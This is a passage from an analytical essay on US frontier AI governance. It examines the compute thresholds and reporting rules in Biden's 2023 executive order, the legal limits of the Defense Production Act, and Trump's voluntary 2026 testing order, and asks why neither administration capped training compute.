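- performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or could easily be modified to do so.

The order gives three examples of the last condition: making it substantially easier for non-experts to build weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model that refuses dangerous requests still meets the definition if it has the underlying ability.

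The definition describes the government's concerns, but a company could not easily apply it to a model it had not yet trained. *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (Henshall, 2023) reports that Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security said experts did not know how to identify sufficiently dangerous models. Section 4.2(b) therefore told the Secretary of Commerce to write technical conditions and update them regularly. Three interim thresholds applied until the Secretary wrote the first conditions.

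| What had to be reported | Interim threshold | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Any model | More than 10^26 operations in training | About five times the estimate for GPT-4 |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations in training | About a third of the figure for GPT-3 |
| A computing cluster in one data center, with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second | A theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second | 100,000 H100 chips |

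All three thresholds count integer and floating-point operations at any precision, so a company could not avoid them by training with 16-bit numbers, a method that might have let it avoid Miotti's treaty.

In practice, the interim thresholds replaced the definition. Developers had to report a model trained with more than 10^26 operations even if it was harmless, but not a general model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations that could help an amateur make a weapon. The biological threshold also fits the definition poorly. A model trained only on protein data is not trained on broad data or useful in a wide range of contexts, yet the order was clearly intended to cover some such models.

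The biological threshold could also affect much smaller organizations. Sixteen H100 GPUs running at 40% of their top speed would pass 10^23 operations in about six months, so a university department could reach the threshold. But a developer could avoid it by mixing in enough other data that biological data was not the majority. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* pointed out that such a model might escape closer oversight even with a large share of biological data and more than 10^23 operations.

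### How high were the thresholds?

A cluster exactly at the reporting threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would take this long to train a model at the general threshold:

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days

Real training runs are slower. At 40% of the maximum:

10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^20) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days

At that pace, the same cluster could repeat GPT-4's training in about six days.

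A slower cluster can do the same training if it runs for longer. The imaginary company's 95,000 A100 chips have a combined theoretical speed of about 3 × 10^19 operations per second, less than a third of the cluster threshold. The company would have had to report the model it trained there over 100 days, but not the cluster. The government could have learned from cluster reports where the fastest training was possible, but the reports would have missed some clusters that could train a covered model.

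The models of 2023 fell just short of the general threshold. Henshall's article, published in TIME two days after Biden signed the order, gives a second-hand account of the reason from Scharre, who had attended a briefing on the order. According to Scharre, an unnamed administration official said the threshold was meant to exclude current models but would probably include the next generation.

The numbers are consistent with that account. The general threshold was 4.8 times GPT-4's estimated training compute, or about two and a quarter doublings. Henshall cited an Epoch AI finding that training compute had been doubling every six months. At that rate, a model would have passed the threshold in the spring of 2024, about 14 months after GPT-4's release, but it took almost two years.

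### What companies had to report

The order gave Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports, using the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial support for national defense. Companies that were developing covered models, or showed an intent to, would have to provide information on four subjects:

- **Training plans:** any current or planned work on training, developing or producing such models.
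- **Security during training:** the physical and digital protections against sophisticated attackers.
- **Model weights:** who owns and holds the parameters, and how the company protects them.
- **Red-team results:** how the model did in tests, and what the company had done to meet its safety objectives.

Companies, other organizations and individuals that owned large clusters had to report where the clusters were and how much computing power each had.

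The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the parent agency of the AI Safety Institute, had 270 days to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies only had to report the results of tests they had already run on four subjects: biological weapons, software flaws, the use of tools to influence events, and self-replication. All four also appear in the July commitments. The order's list omitted bias, chemical weapons, and radiological weapons.

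Under the order, a company that had never tested whether its model could help with biological weapons had no result to report. Once NIST's guidance was ready, companies would have to report results from "relevant" tests based on it. That might have pressured them to run the tests, but the order still did not directly require any particular one.

### What the order left out

Suppose the imaginary company had told the government about its run, described its security, and trained the model, and its testers then found that the model could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. The company would have to report the result and any countermeasures it had taken. Section 4.2 does not specify what would happen next. It sets no passing score, requires no license, and gives officials no procedure for delaying the release or stopping further training. It also does not limit the size of a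 training run, so the company could follow one reported run with another ten times as large.

People who had studied the order disagreed about whether the government could act anyway. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told CNBC the day after the signing that the reports would let officials judge whether a company's precautions were enough, and that officials planned to hold companies accountable. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, expected the government to use the broad powers of the Defense Production Act to block the release of an unsafe model or even order its deletion. Charles Blanchard, a former general counsel of the Air Force, thought using the act against an unsafe model's developer "would be a stretch". Helen Toner told Henshall it was "totally unclear" what would happen if a company reported a failed test.

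Toner's answer fits the text best. Officials who learned of a dangerous model could have called the company, warned other agencies or tried to use another law, and most companies would probably have cooperated. But a company that refused could have forced a legal fight at a critical time.

Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists warned that a compute threshold might encourage developers to stay just below it while getting the same performance, especially if they worried about their trade secrets. This incentive was probably weak for the leading companies, which had much more to gain from a better model than from avoiding the reporting requirement.

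### Foreign customers of American clouds

A foreign company could train a model on chips rented from an American cloud provider. The order addressed this separately, under emergency powers concerning foreign cyberattacks. It told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report when a foreign customer used their services to train a large model that could help with such attacks. Each report would have to identify the customer and disclose the existence of the training run.

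Under the rules the order called for, foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to report such runs to the American provider, which would pass the reports to Commerce. The provider would have to cut off any reseller that did not comply. Commerce also had to propose rules for checking the identity of resellers' foreign customers and recording their names, addresses, payments, contact details and IP addresses.

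The cloud rule had a narrower interim test than the one for American developers. It covered a foreign customer's model only if training used more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second. If a foreign firm had rented the imaginary company's 95,000 chips for the same 100-day run, the provider would not have had to report it, because the cluster was too slow. An American company would have had to report the same run. The gap is odd, since the government usually had fewer other ways to learn about a foreign company's plans than about an American one's.

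The cloud provisions only collected information. They did not forbid foreign customers to train large models.

### From a survey to a proposed rule

On 26 January 2024, just before the Commerce Department's 90-day deadline, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning covered models. The answers were the first reports under the order. Such answers are generally confidential by law, so the public cannot judge how much the government learned from them.

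In September, the bureau proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register (2024). It kept the threshold for general models but made other changes.

| | Executive order, interim rules | Commerce proposal, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations | The same |
| Biological models | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster speed | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20, without sparsity |
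| Network between machines | Faster than 100 gigabits per second | Faster than 300 gigabits per second |
| Location of a cluster | One data center | No such condition |
| Timing | "On an ongoing basis" | Every quarter, including plans for the next six months |

The proposed rule excluded sparsity, a technique that lets a chip skip calculations involving zeros. Manufacturers sometimes advertise the higher speed it makes possible, so two companies with the same chips could otherwise have reported different figures. For the same reason, the proposal specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations.

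The proposal also defined training to include fine-tuning, so the company that trimmed its main run to 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP and then did 10% more work on the model would have been training in both stages. But the reporting duty applied to "any AI model training run" above 10^26 FLOP, and the proposal was unclear on whether separate stages counted as one run. The company's lawyers could have argued that it had done two smaller runs.

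A company above a threshold would first email the bureau a short notice. The bureau would reply with questions about the four subjects in the order and anything else relevant to safety or national security, and the company would have 30 days to answer. If the imaginary company planned to start its run on 1 December, it would have to mention the run in its 15 October notice. Its answers would arrive before training began if the bureau replied quickly.

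Quarterly reporting was convenient for companies, but it suited an industry survey better than a warning system because notice of a sudden decision could come late. If the company decided on 20 October to start its 100-day run on 1 November, its next notice would not be due until 15 January, when the run was three-quarters finished. Companies also did not have to wait for a response before releasing a model, so the government might have received some test results only after the release.

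After reporting, a company with no further covered activity would have to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, all of them well-resourced technology companies. It put the total work for new respondents at 5,000 hours a year. Split among 15 companies, that would be about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one employee's time, which would cost far less than a frontier training run.

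The range of zero to 15 also shows how little the government knew almost a year after the order. The bureau noted that the model threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use", so most early reports would have covered plans and clusters.

### Had any model crossed a threshold?

President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. No publicly released model was known to have passed the general threshold by then. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler found no official report of one, and *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), posted the month after the revocation, also reported no known case. Among the models released before the revocation for which Epoch AI gives a figure, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra used the most training compute, about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or half the threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used about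 3.8 × 10^25. Epoch AI has no figure for some others, including OpenAI's o1.

xAI's Grok-3, the first known model above the threshold, came out in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) notes that models come out some time after they are trained, so Grok-3 may have crossed the threshold while the order was still in force, and a simple calculation suggests it did.

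Epoch AI estimates that training Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. If the run had still been below 10^26 on 20 January, when Trump took office, at least 3.6 × 10^26 would have remained. Even if xAI had kept training until the last day of February, it would have had only 39 days, or about 3.4 million seconds:

3.6 × 10^26 ÷ (3.4 × 10^6) ≈ 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP/s

At 40% of top speed, that would take about 270,000 H100s running without a break, an exceptionally large cluster for the time, and would leave no time to test the model or prepare its release. If Epoch AI's estimate is roughly right, Grok-3 very probably passed 10^26 before the revocation. Either way, xAI would have had to report its plans earlier, because the order covered planned training as well as finished models.

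At least one American model had openly crossed the biological threshold. EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3* describes a protein model with 98 billion parameters, trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, about ten times the threshold. The company launched it on 25 June 2024, according to Amazon's *EvolutionaryScale Launches with ESM3*. ESM3 learned from protein structures and functions as well as sequences, so a lawyer might have argued about whether its data was "primarily" sequences, but the lower threshold was meant for this sort of model. The September proposal would have left it to the separate survey.

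Finished models thus began to cross the general threshold only as the order ended. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* counted two public models above 10^26 in April 2025. If the order had survived, the number of reportable models would have grown quickly, and officials could have seen whether the reports were useful.

### After the revocation

The July 2023 commitments did not depend on the order, so revoking it did not formally end them, but they were only promises. The 10^26 figure also outlasted the order. The Biden administration used it to decide which models needed protection under the AI Diffusion Framework, issued in its last days to control exports of advanced AI, and California and New York later adopted it for their own laws.

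Trump resisted new federal rules for well over a year. Then, on 2 June 2026, he signed an order telling agencies to design a voluntary framework for working with frontier developers before they release models more widely. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) notes that the order does not require licenses or approval before release. Trump had withdrawn an earlier version on 21 May, reportedly because he feared it would hold American companies back against Chinese competitors. That draft reportedly sought government access to the most capable models up to 90 days before release, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026).

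The 2026 order identifies models by testing their abilities. It gave agencies including the Treasury and the National Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and deciding which count as "covered frontier models", according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). A small model with dangerous skills could therefore be covered, whereas Biden's interim threshold could cover a small model only if it was a biological one. But outsiders cannot check a classified test, and the framework is voluntary, so developers can decline to take part. Biden's order used a cruder measure but required companies to report models above the threshold.

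## Why did the United States choose testing and reporting over a cap?

Biden and Trump disagreed about most of AI policy, yet each signed an order to gather information about frontier models while leaving developers free to train them. No known document shows that Biden's staff considered and rejected a compute cap, so their reasons have to be inferred from the law they used, the advice they heard and the politics of the time. Trump's order of June 2026 is a partial test of those reasons, because it shows which ones still applied under a president who had revoked Biden's order.

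### What the Defense Production Act lets a president demand

Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order*, a law firm's note to clients, explains that an executive order can bind private companies only if the Constitution or an act of Congress gives the president that power. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War so the government could get industry to make what the military needed.

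The Defense Production Act's powers vary greatly in strength. Title I lets the president move government orders to the front of the queue, make companies accept contracts, and allocate materials, services and facilities. Title VII includes a power to demand information. Biden used only Title VII, according to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

The U.S. Code section *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* gives the president broad power to require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony from anyone. Officials must first define the scope and purpose of the inquiry and make sure no federal agency already has adequate data. If someone defies a subpoena, a court can order them to comply and treat further refusal as contempt. Willful refusal is also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000,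 up to a year in prison, or both.

If the imaginary company had refused to report its run of 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP, the fine would have been trivial compared with its chip bill of about $70 million, but its executives would have worried about contempt of court and prison. If it had reported truthfully, it would have fully met its obligations. A court can forbid violations of the act, but training a large model does not violate it.

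A president who wanted a cap might have tried Title I instead, by treating computing power as a service to ration. The text allows allocation "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as the president thinks necessary for national defense. No administration has tried this with training runs, and it would have been legally risky. Rozenshtein notes that presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, and that courts have become skeptical of executive claims to vast authority based on ambiguous wording. In addition, Congress wrote Title I to increase production for defense, whereas a cap would reduce production.

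A halt to AI work could also raise constitutional problems. Mark and Scher (2025) argue that the First Amendment probably covers the algorithms behind a model but not its parameters. They regard classifying AI research as a classic prior restraint, a government order that stops speech before it happens, and see a similar problem with restricting open model releases or API access. These objections apply more directly to publication rules and research bans than to a limit on how many operations a data center may perform. Mark and Scher also conclude that Congress must authorize such restrictions.

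Other lawyers reached a similar view. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* says that a robust system for tracking and licensing frontier models "would almost certainly require new legislation", although existing laws might achieve some of its goals. The findings of a later Senate bill cite testimony that the government might lack the authority to respond adequately to the risks from frontier models.

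### Did the reporting rule already go too far?

Some critics thought Biden had exceeded his powers even by asking for information. In January 2024, just before the first major deadlines, Republican Senator Mike Rounds said, "There's not a national emergency" on AI. Although he had worked with Schumer on AI legislation, Rounds said this was "not necessarily what the Defense Production Act was made for", POLITICO's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* reported. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* warned that stretching the act could jeopardize its use in real crises.

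The fullest legal criticism came from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, pointed out that the act ties its information power to "the enforcement or administration" of the act itself. The act's purpose is to secure the goods and services the country needs for national defense. Past presidents had used it for minerals, vaccines and ventilators, but Mehra argued that AI was not in short supply. In her view, the reports would serve a different purpose, helping officials design future regulations. She also cited the Supreme Court case over President Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War to show that courts do not automatically accept a president's view of his own powers.

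One reasonable answer is that since 2003 the act has expressly allowed the president to collect information for studies of how well American industry can support national defense, and the Commerce Department began with a survey of companies. Mehra also relied heavily on the order's broader aims, such as preventing discrimination and labeling AI-generated content, but the reports covered matters much closer to defense, including theft by sophisticated attackers and tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons. She accepted that a president could probably require companies to disclose security vulnerabilities if the order aimed at threats from foreign adversaries. Trump revoked the order the month her paper appeared, before a court had settled the question.

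If lawyers could seriously dispute a demand for reports under the Defense Production Act of 1950, a cap imposed under the same act would have been much harder to defend. That is a good explanation for why the executive order contained no cap, but it does not explain why the July 2023 commitments also lacked one, since they were voluntary and needed no legal authority. Officials could have asked the seven companies to promise not to train models above a certain size, but the companies promised tests, security and reports. Either nobody asked for a size limit or the companies would not agree to one, and in neither case was the reason a lack of legal authority.

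### What experts thought was ready

Toner and Fist provide the best contemporary record of expert opinion on what the government could do. Their organizations, CSET and the Center for a New American Security, held workshops in the summer of 2023 with people from universities, civil society and industry, some of whom were skeptical of regulating frontier AI at all. Microsoft and OpenAI staff contributed technical advice, and Toner sat on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit.

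The participants had trouble with the first step, defining what a law would cover. "Frontier" can mean the most advanced models at any given time, or every model above some level of risk. Under the second meaning, the law eventually covers models far behind the leaders. Toner and Fist preferred the first meaning because they thought the immediate task was to help the government follow an uncertain technology.

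They gave three reasons why many stricter rules would be difficult to put into law at the time:

- Developers had no mature set of best practices for managing the risks.
- Government agencies lacked expertise.
- A heavy burden would encourage developers to build systems that fell outside the rules.

Some or all of these problems affected licenses to train, required safety measures and prescribed tests. The third also counts against a cap. Toner and Fist compared compute thresholds to the American rule that banks report transactions above $10,000, which has led people to split large sums into smaller ones. Developers have a much stronger reason to evade a cap than a reporting rule, because reporting is a nuisance but a cap can keep them from building their next product. Toner and Fist also worried that strict rules for large clusters of advanced chips might push developers toward scattered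 or less advanced hardware, which regulators would find harder to track.

Workshop participants considered reporting "shovel-ready" and suggested a register of frontier models that a small office could manage. They ranked rules against theft next, because standards already existed for other kinds of software. The 2023 order resembled this advice in requiring reports on training plans, test results and security. But there is no direct evidence that the White House took the idea from the workshops, and several other groups were proposing similar rules.

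The government was short of AI expertise. On 19 September 2023, six weeks before Biden signed the order, Gregory Allen, who had worked at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, testified before a Senate subcommittee. He said the center had permission for 100 staff, but the military might assign it people who knew nothing about AI, and there was no course to send them on (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Advanced Technology*, 2023).

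The witnesses also disagreed about the danger. Jeff Alstott of the RAND Corporation, a research organization that often advises the government, said existing AI could help terrorists cause a pandemic. But RAND had not finished its experiment comparing teams with and without AI. Dewey Murdick, the director of CSET, thought dangerous biological information was already very easy to find and that other measures, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, probably deserved higher priority.

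This much ignorance is a good reason to collect information, but it does not by itself rule out a cap. Supporters of a cap argued that if nobody can tell which training run will be dangerous, governments should stop the large ones. Someone who prefers reporting must also believe that the next generation of models probably won't cause a catastrophe, or that officials will have time to act once they learn more. There is no evidence that Biden's staff stated this belief explicitly, but a threshold just above the models of 2023 makes sense only if they held it.

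### Congress had no agreed alternative

Senator Mitt Romney, the senior Republican on that subcommittee, told the witnesses he was more frightened by AI than hopeful about it. He had heard proposals for a new agency, trials before release and control of advanced chips, and said he did not know whether controlling chips was realistic. He admitted that he understood about half of the witnesses' recommendations, and said it was "just not going to happen" that senators would work out the details and draft a bill.

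He was right about the next few years. Mehra found that by January 2025 members of Congress had introduced more than 120 AI bills, but only a handful had become law. Most of those were parts of larger packages and promoted research instead of restraining developers. The White House therefore had no recent statute to build on and little prospect of getting one. Inaction did not always come from complacency, since Romney himself feared AI.

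The subcommittee's chair, Maggie Hassan, wanted Congress eventually to require that AI chips run only systems that were safe by design. Murdick replied that he knew of no clear way to build such controls into hardware and that the question needed basic research. A cap would have needed inspections and tracking that the United States had not set up, though not chips that could recognize unsafe software.

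At Schumer's forum on 6 December 2023, Malo Bourgon of MIRI wanted preparations for an international halt, while Andrew Ng wanted the law to leave general-purpose models alone and regulate their applications. Their positions left little common ground for a law on frontier models. The forum took place five weeks after Biden signed the order, too late to influence it, but the same division had been visible all year.

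People could support testing for different reasons. Bourgon wanted tests because they might show when to stop development. Altman and Amodei wanted them partly so that development could continue with public confidence. The leading companies had already promised some testing in July, and the order called for results on subjects those promises covered. The companies that a cap would have restrained did not give it comparable support.

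However, POLITICO reported in January 2024 that industry advocates opposed the compulsory reports. They had accepted testing as a voluntary commitment but disliked having to tell the government about it. The White House could have stopped at the July commitments if it had only been following industry's wishes. The companies' attitude made reporting easier to adopt than a cap, but officials still imposed a requirement that part of the industry resisted.

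### Who shaped the order?

Biden himself took a close interest in AI. In March 2023 his science adviser, Arati Prabhakar, brought a laptop into the Oval Office to show him what the new systems could do (Levy, 2024, *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar*). The Cabinet and the president's science advisory council each discussed AI at two meetings. Four days before the signing, Biden gathered his aides for a final review, which was scheduled for 30 minutes and lasted 70, according to Fortune (2023).

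Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, oversaw national AI policy, according to Tech Policy Press' *Bruce Reed*. In an interview for a news report in Fortune, he said Biden "was as impressed and alarmed as anyone". Reed's remark helps explain why the White House acted, but someone equally alarmed could have favored a pause or a license.

Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown professor who became one of Biden's leading technology advisers, helped write the administration's AI policies. His background later became part of a dispute about outside influence. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes how Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, brought Buchanan from CSET into the White House under a law that lets agencies borrow university staff. Matheny later became RAND's chief executive.

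The grant-maker Open Philanthropy provided nearly all of CSET's money at the time, $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Open Philanthropy's main donors were Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also a major early investor in Anthropic. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz wrote to federal agencies that such arrangements let large AI companies influence policy from the inside and pursue an anti-competitive agenda.

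Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had broken no law or ethics rule and had taken orders only from Biden and his senior aides. He pointed out that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan's salary, but the federal government reimbursed the university every month. The Examiner accepted that donors often support people who already agree with them, so the funding does not prove that donors dictated Buchanan's views.

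We can check how closely the order followed the views of experts in this network by comparing it with RAND's public advice. Alstott, who had worked on technology policy in the White House before joining RAND, gave the subcommittee six recommendations. Four concern AI developers and the computing power they use.

| What Alstott recommended in September 2023 | What the order did in October 2023 |
|---|---|
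| Require owners to report large clusters, for example those with more than 10,000 advanced chips, and to secure them | Required reports on clusters equivalent to about 100,000 H100s, with no security standard |
| Check the identity of anyone running a very large computation on such clusters | Called for rules on checking foreign customers of cloud providers |
| Require protection against theft for models several times larger than any yet made | Required companies to report their protections for models above 10^26 operations, about five times the estimate for GPT-4 |
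| Require independent assessments before, during and after training, and allow officials to hold back unsafe models | Required companies to report their own test results, with no procedure for holding back a model |

The similarities are clear, especially in the size of the models covered. They are consistent with the White House and RAND drawing on the same ideas, but they do not prove that RAND staff wrote any part of the order. The differences are more relevant to why the order had no cap. Alstott compared his assessments to the government's review of rocket launches and wanted officials to be able to stop further development. If people from this network pushed for their own policy, they got only the weaker part of it, without the power to stop development.

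Cruz's accusation therefore explains little about why the order stopped at reporting. The network may have helped persuade the administration to take catastrophic risks seriously, but Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky wanted a stronger response. He wrote that October that the world would pause immediately if it were up to him.

### Limits on China's chips but not on America's

The United States did not limit American training runs, but it was already restricting China's access to computing power. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began blocking sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and it tightened the rules in October 2023, less than two weeks before Biden signed his order. The Washington Examiner says the aim was to hold back Chinese AI development and names Buchanan as one of the people behind the policy.

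Export controls restrict who can buy certain chips, while a compute cap would limit how many operations a developer may perform. Under export controls, a Chinese company could still train a large model with older or smuggled hardware. The controls also have familiar loopholes. Morrison Foerster recalls that Nvidia responded for a time by designing chips just below the legal limits, and the law firm expected American developers to respond similarly to the 2023 reporting thresholds.

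Still, the controls show that Biden's officials thought the government could use chips to influence who built powerful AI. They were also willing to make American companies lose sales, as Nvidia did. It is therefore hard to argue that they rejected a domestic cap because they thought computing power was impossible to control. They limited chip exports but did not cap domestic training partly because Congress has given the executive branch a clear power to refuse exports and no similar power over training.

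Buchanan's goal also helps explain the choice. He told the Washington Examiner that he had worked for his entire career to ensure that the United States, not China, led the world in AI and that the technology was safe. Testing American models and withholding chips from China are compatible with both aims. A domestic cap would put those aims in conflict, because it would slow American companies while Chinese companies continued with whatever chips they had.

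Some critics thought even reporting would hurt American competitiveness. Mehra wrote that the order's thresholds and disclosures would slow American developers, and that the surest way to lose a technology race is "to tie your shoelaces together at the starting line." The comparison fits a cap much better than a reporting rule, which the Commerce Department expected to take respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year. Alstott, however, had told the senators that oversight would make American products more reliable and so more competitive.

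Competition with China is a plausible reason the United States did not adopt a compute cap in 2023, but officials did not say publicly that it was the deciding one. In 2026 the president did say this about a much milder measure.

### The same choice in 2026

By May 2026, alarm over Anthropic's Mythos had led the Trump administration to consider government review of new models before release. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* called this a Biden-era idea that Trump's officials had mocked.

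For a few weeks the administration seemed ready to go further than Biden. According to news reports, a planned order might require testing and government approval. Kevin Hassett, a senior White House economic adviser, told Fox Business that companies might release future models after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", as quoted by Encode. Gary Marcus had recommended much the same standard to the Senate three years earlier.

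Trump canceled the May draft, which reportedly asked for up to 90 days of access, saying it could have hurt American competitiveness. Axios reported that he did so after David Sacks, his former AI czar and still a White House adviser, got involved, though Trump was not keen on the draft either. In later negotiations, some people wanted to make the tests mandatory. Sacks won a voluntary system, a 30-day period and a guarantee that the order would apply only to advanced models. He and Ryan Baasch, an economic official, also pushed for the language against licensing.

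The result was Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), works in three steps:

1. The director of the National Security Agency decides how well a model must do on the classified cyber tests to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building meets that standard.
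3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model. The developer and the government can also choose those partners together, so that organizations such as hospitals and banks can repair their systems first.

The order sets no compute threshold, even for reporting. One section states that nothing in it authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. That clause doesn't stop Congress from creating a license or officials from using their powers under other laws.

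In July the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the voluntary design could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, the government defined covered models too narrowly, or 30 days was too short to find the risks. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the administration had finished the framework by 3 August, but the official who confirmed this gave no details. Officials also drafted a further order that called for the leading AI companies to form a self-regulatory body, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that it had stalled.

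### Ten days later, the government blocked a model

On 12 June the Trump administration used export controls against two finished models, ordering Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to *Anthropic is complying with a government order* (Chen, 2026). *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Anthropic disabled both models for every customer.

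Anthropic had widely released Fable 5, a limited version of Mythos 5, that week. The company said that the directive did not specify the government's security concerns, and called the matter a misunderstanding. But it wanted Congress to give the government such a power, with a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

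The June 2026 episode weakens the claim that the executive branch could not stop a model without new legislation. A rule about foreigners cut American customers off from an American product within hours. The rule would work less well against training, because a company could in principle continue with only American staff, and it does not limit the size of a training run. The government still lacks the power to cap compute, but it does have power over released models.

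Another reading is that the June directive reflects a feud between the administration and Anthropic more than AI safety policy. Adam Thierer of the libertarian R Street Institute thought the administration's priority had become "first and foremost taking down Anthropic", as quoted in the institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026). The two sides had already clashed in February, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act because Anthropic would not allow its models to be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein thought Hegseth probably meant Title I, the act's strongest power. That would have been a far more coercive use of the act than the reporting rule that Republicans had called overreach.

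Companies could no longer assume that a voluntary order meant the government would leave them alone. By the end of June, some in the industry wished for a return to Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Companies can plan for a reporting rule with published thresholds more easily than for a directive issued without explanation on a Friday afternoon.

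### Which explanations fit both years?

Competition with China is the strongest explanation. It was a plausible motive in 2023, and in 2026 the fear of weakening American companies stopped a draft that was much milder than a cap. If 90 days of government access seemed too great a burden, a limit on training had no chance. Deadlock in Congress also fits both years, since Congress still had not passed a general law on frontier models by June 2026 and the White House again acted alone.

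Particular people seem to have mattered less than Cruz suggested. Trump's advisers had different backgrounds from Biden's and had attacked his approach, but they also ended up with tests, shared information and no cap. Individuals did affect the terms, since without Sacks the 2026 order might well have been mandatory, or at least have given the government more than 30 days.

Toner and Fist had good reason to call mandatory tests premature in 2023, when nobody agreed on which tests to use. By 2026 the government's own testing center had evaluated more than 40 models, and the government was confident enough in classified measurements of cyber abilities to base an order on them. It still made participation voluntary. Immature tests can't be the main reason for that, especially since some officials wanted to make the same tests compulsory.

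Lack of legal authority is still a strong explanation for the absence of a cap, because no president has found a clear power to limit the size of a domestic training run. It has become a weaker explanation for other measures, and political preference better explains the voluntary tests in 2026. As far as Axios reported it, the argument inside Trump's White House was about whether a mandatory system was desirable, and the June directive showed how far officials could stretch an existing law when they wanted to.

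The two orders are a small sample, and they are not independent. Trump's officials inherited Biden's testing center and its agreements with companies, which made continuing with testing easier than starting something new. A finished model with dangerous skills had also frightened them, and a cap on future training would have done nothing about that model. A president who feared losing control of the next model, as Yudkowsky and Bourgon did, would have had more reason to ask for a cap.
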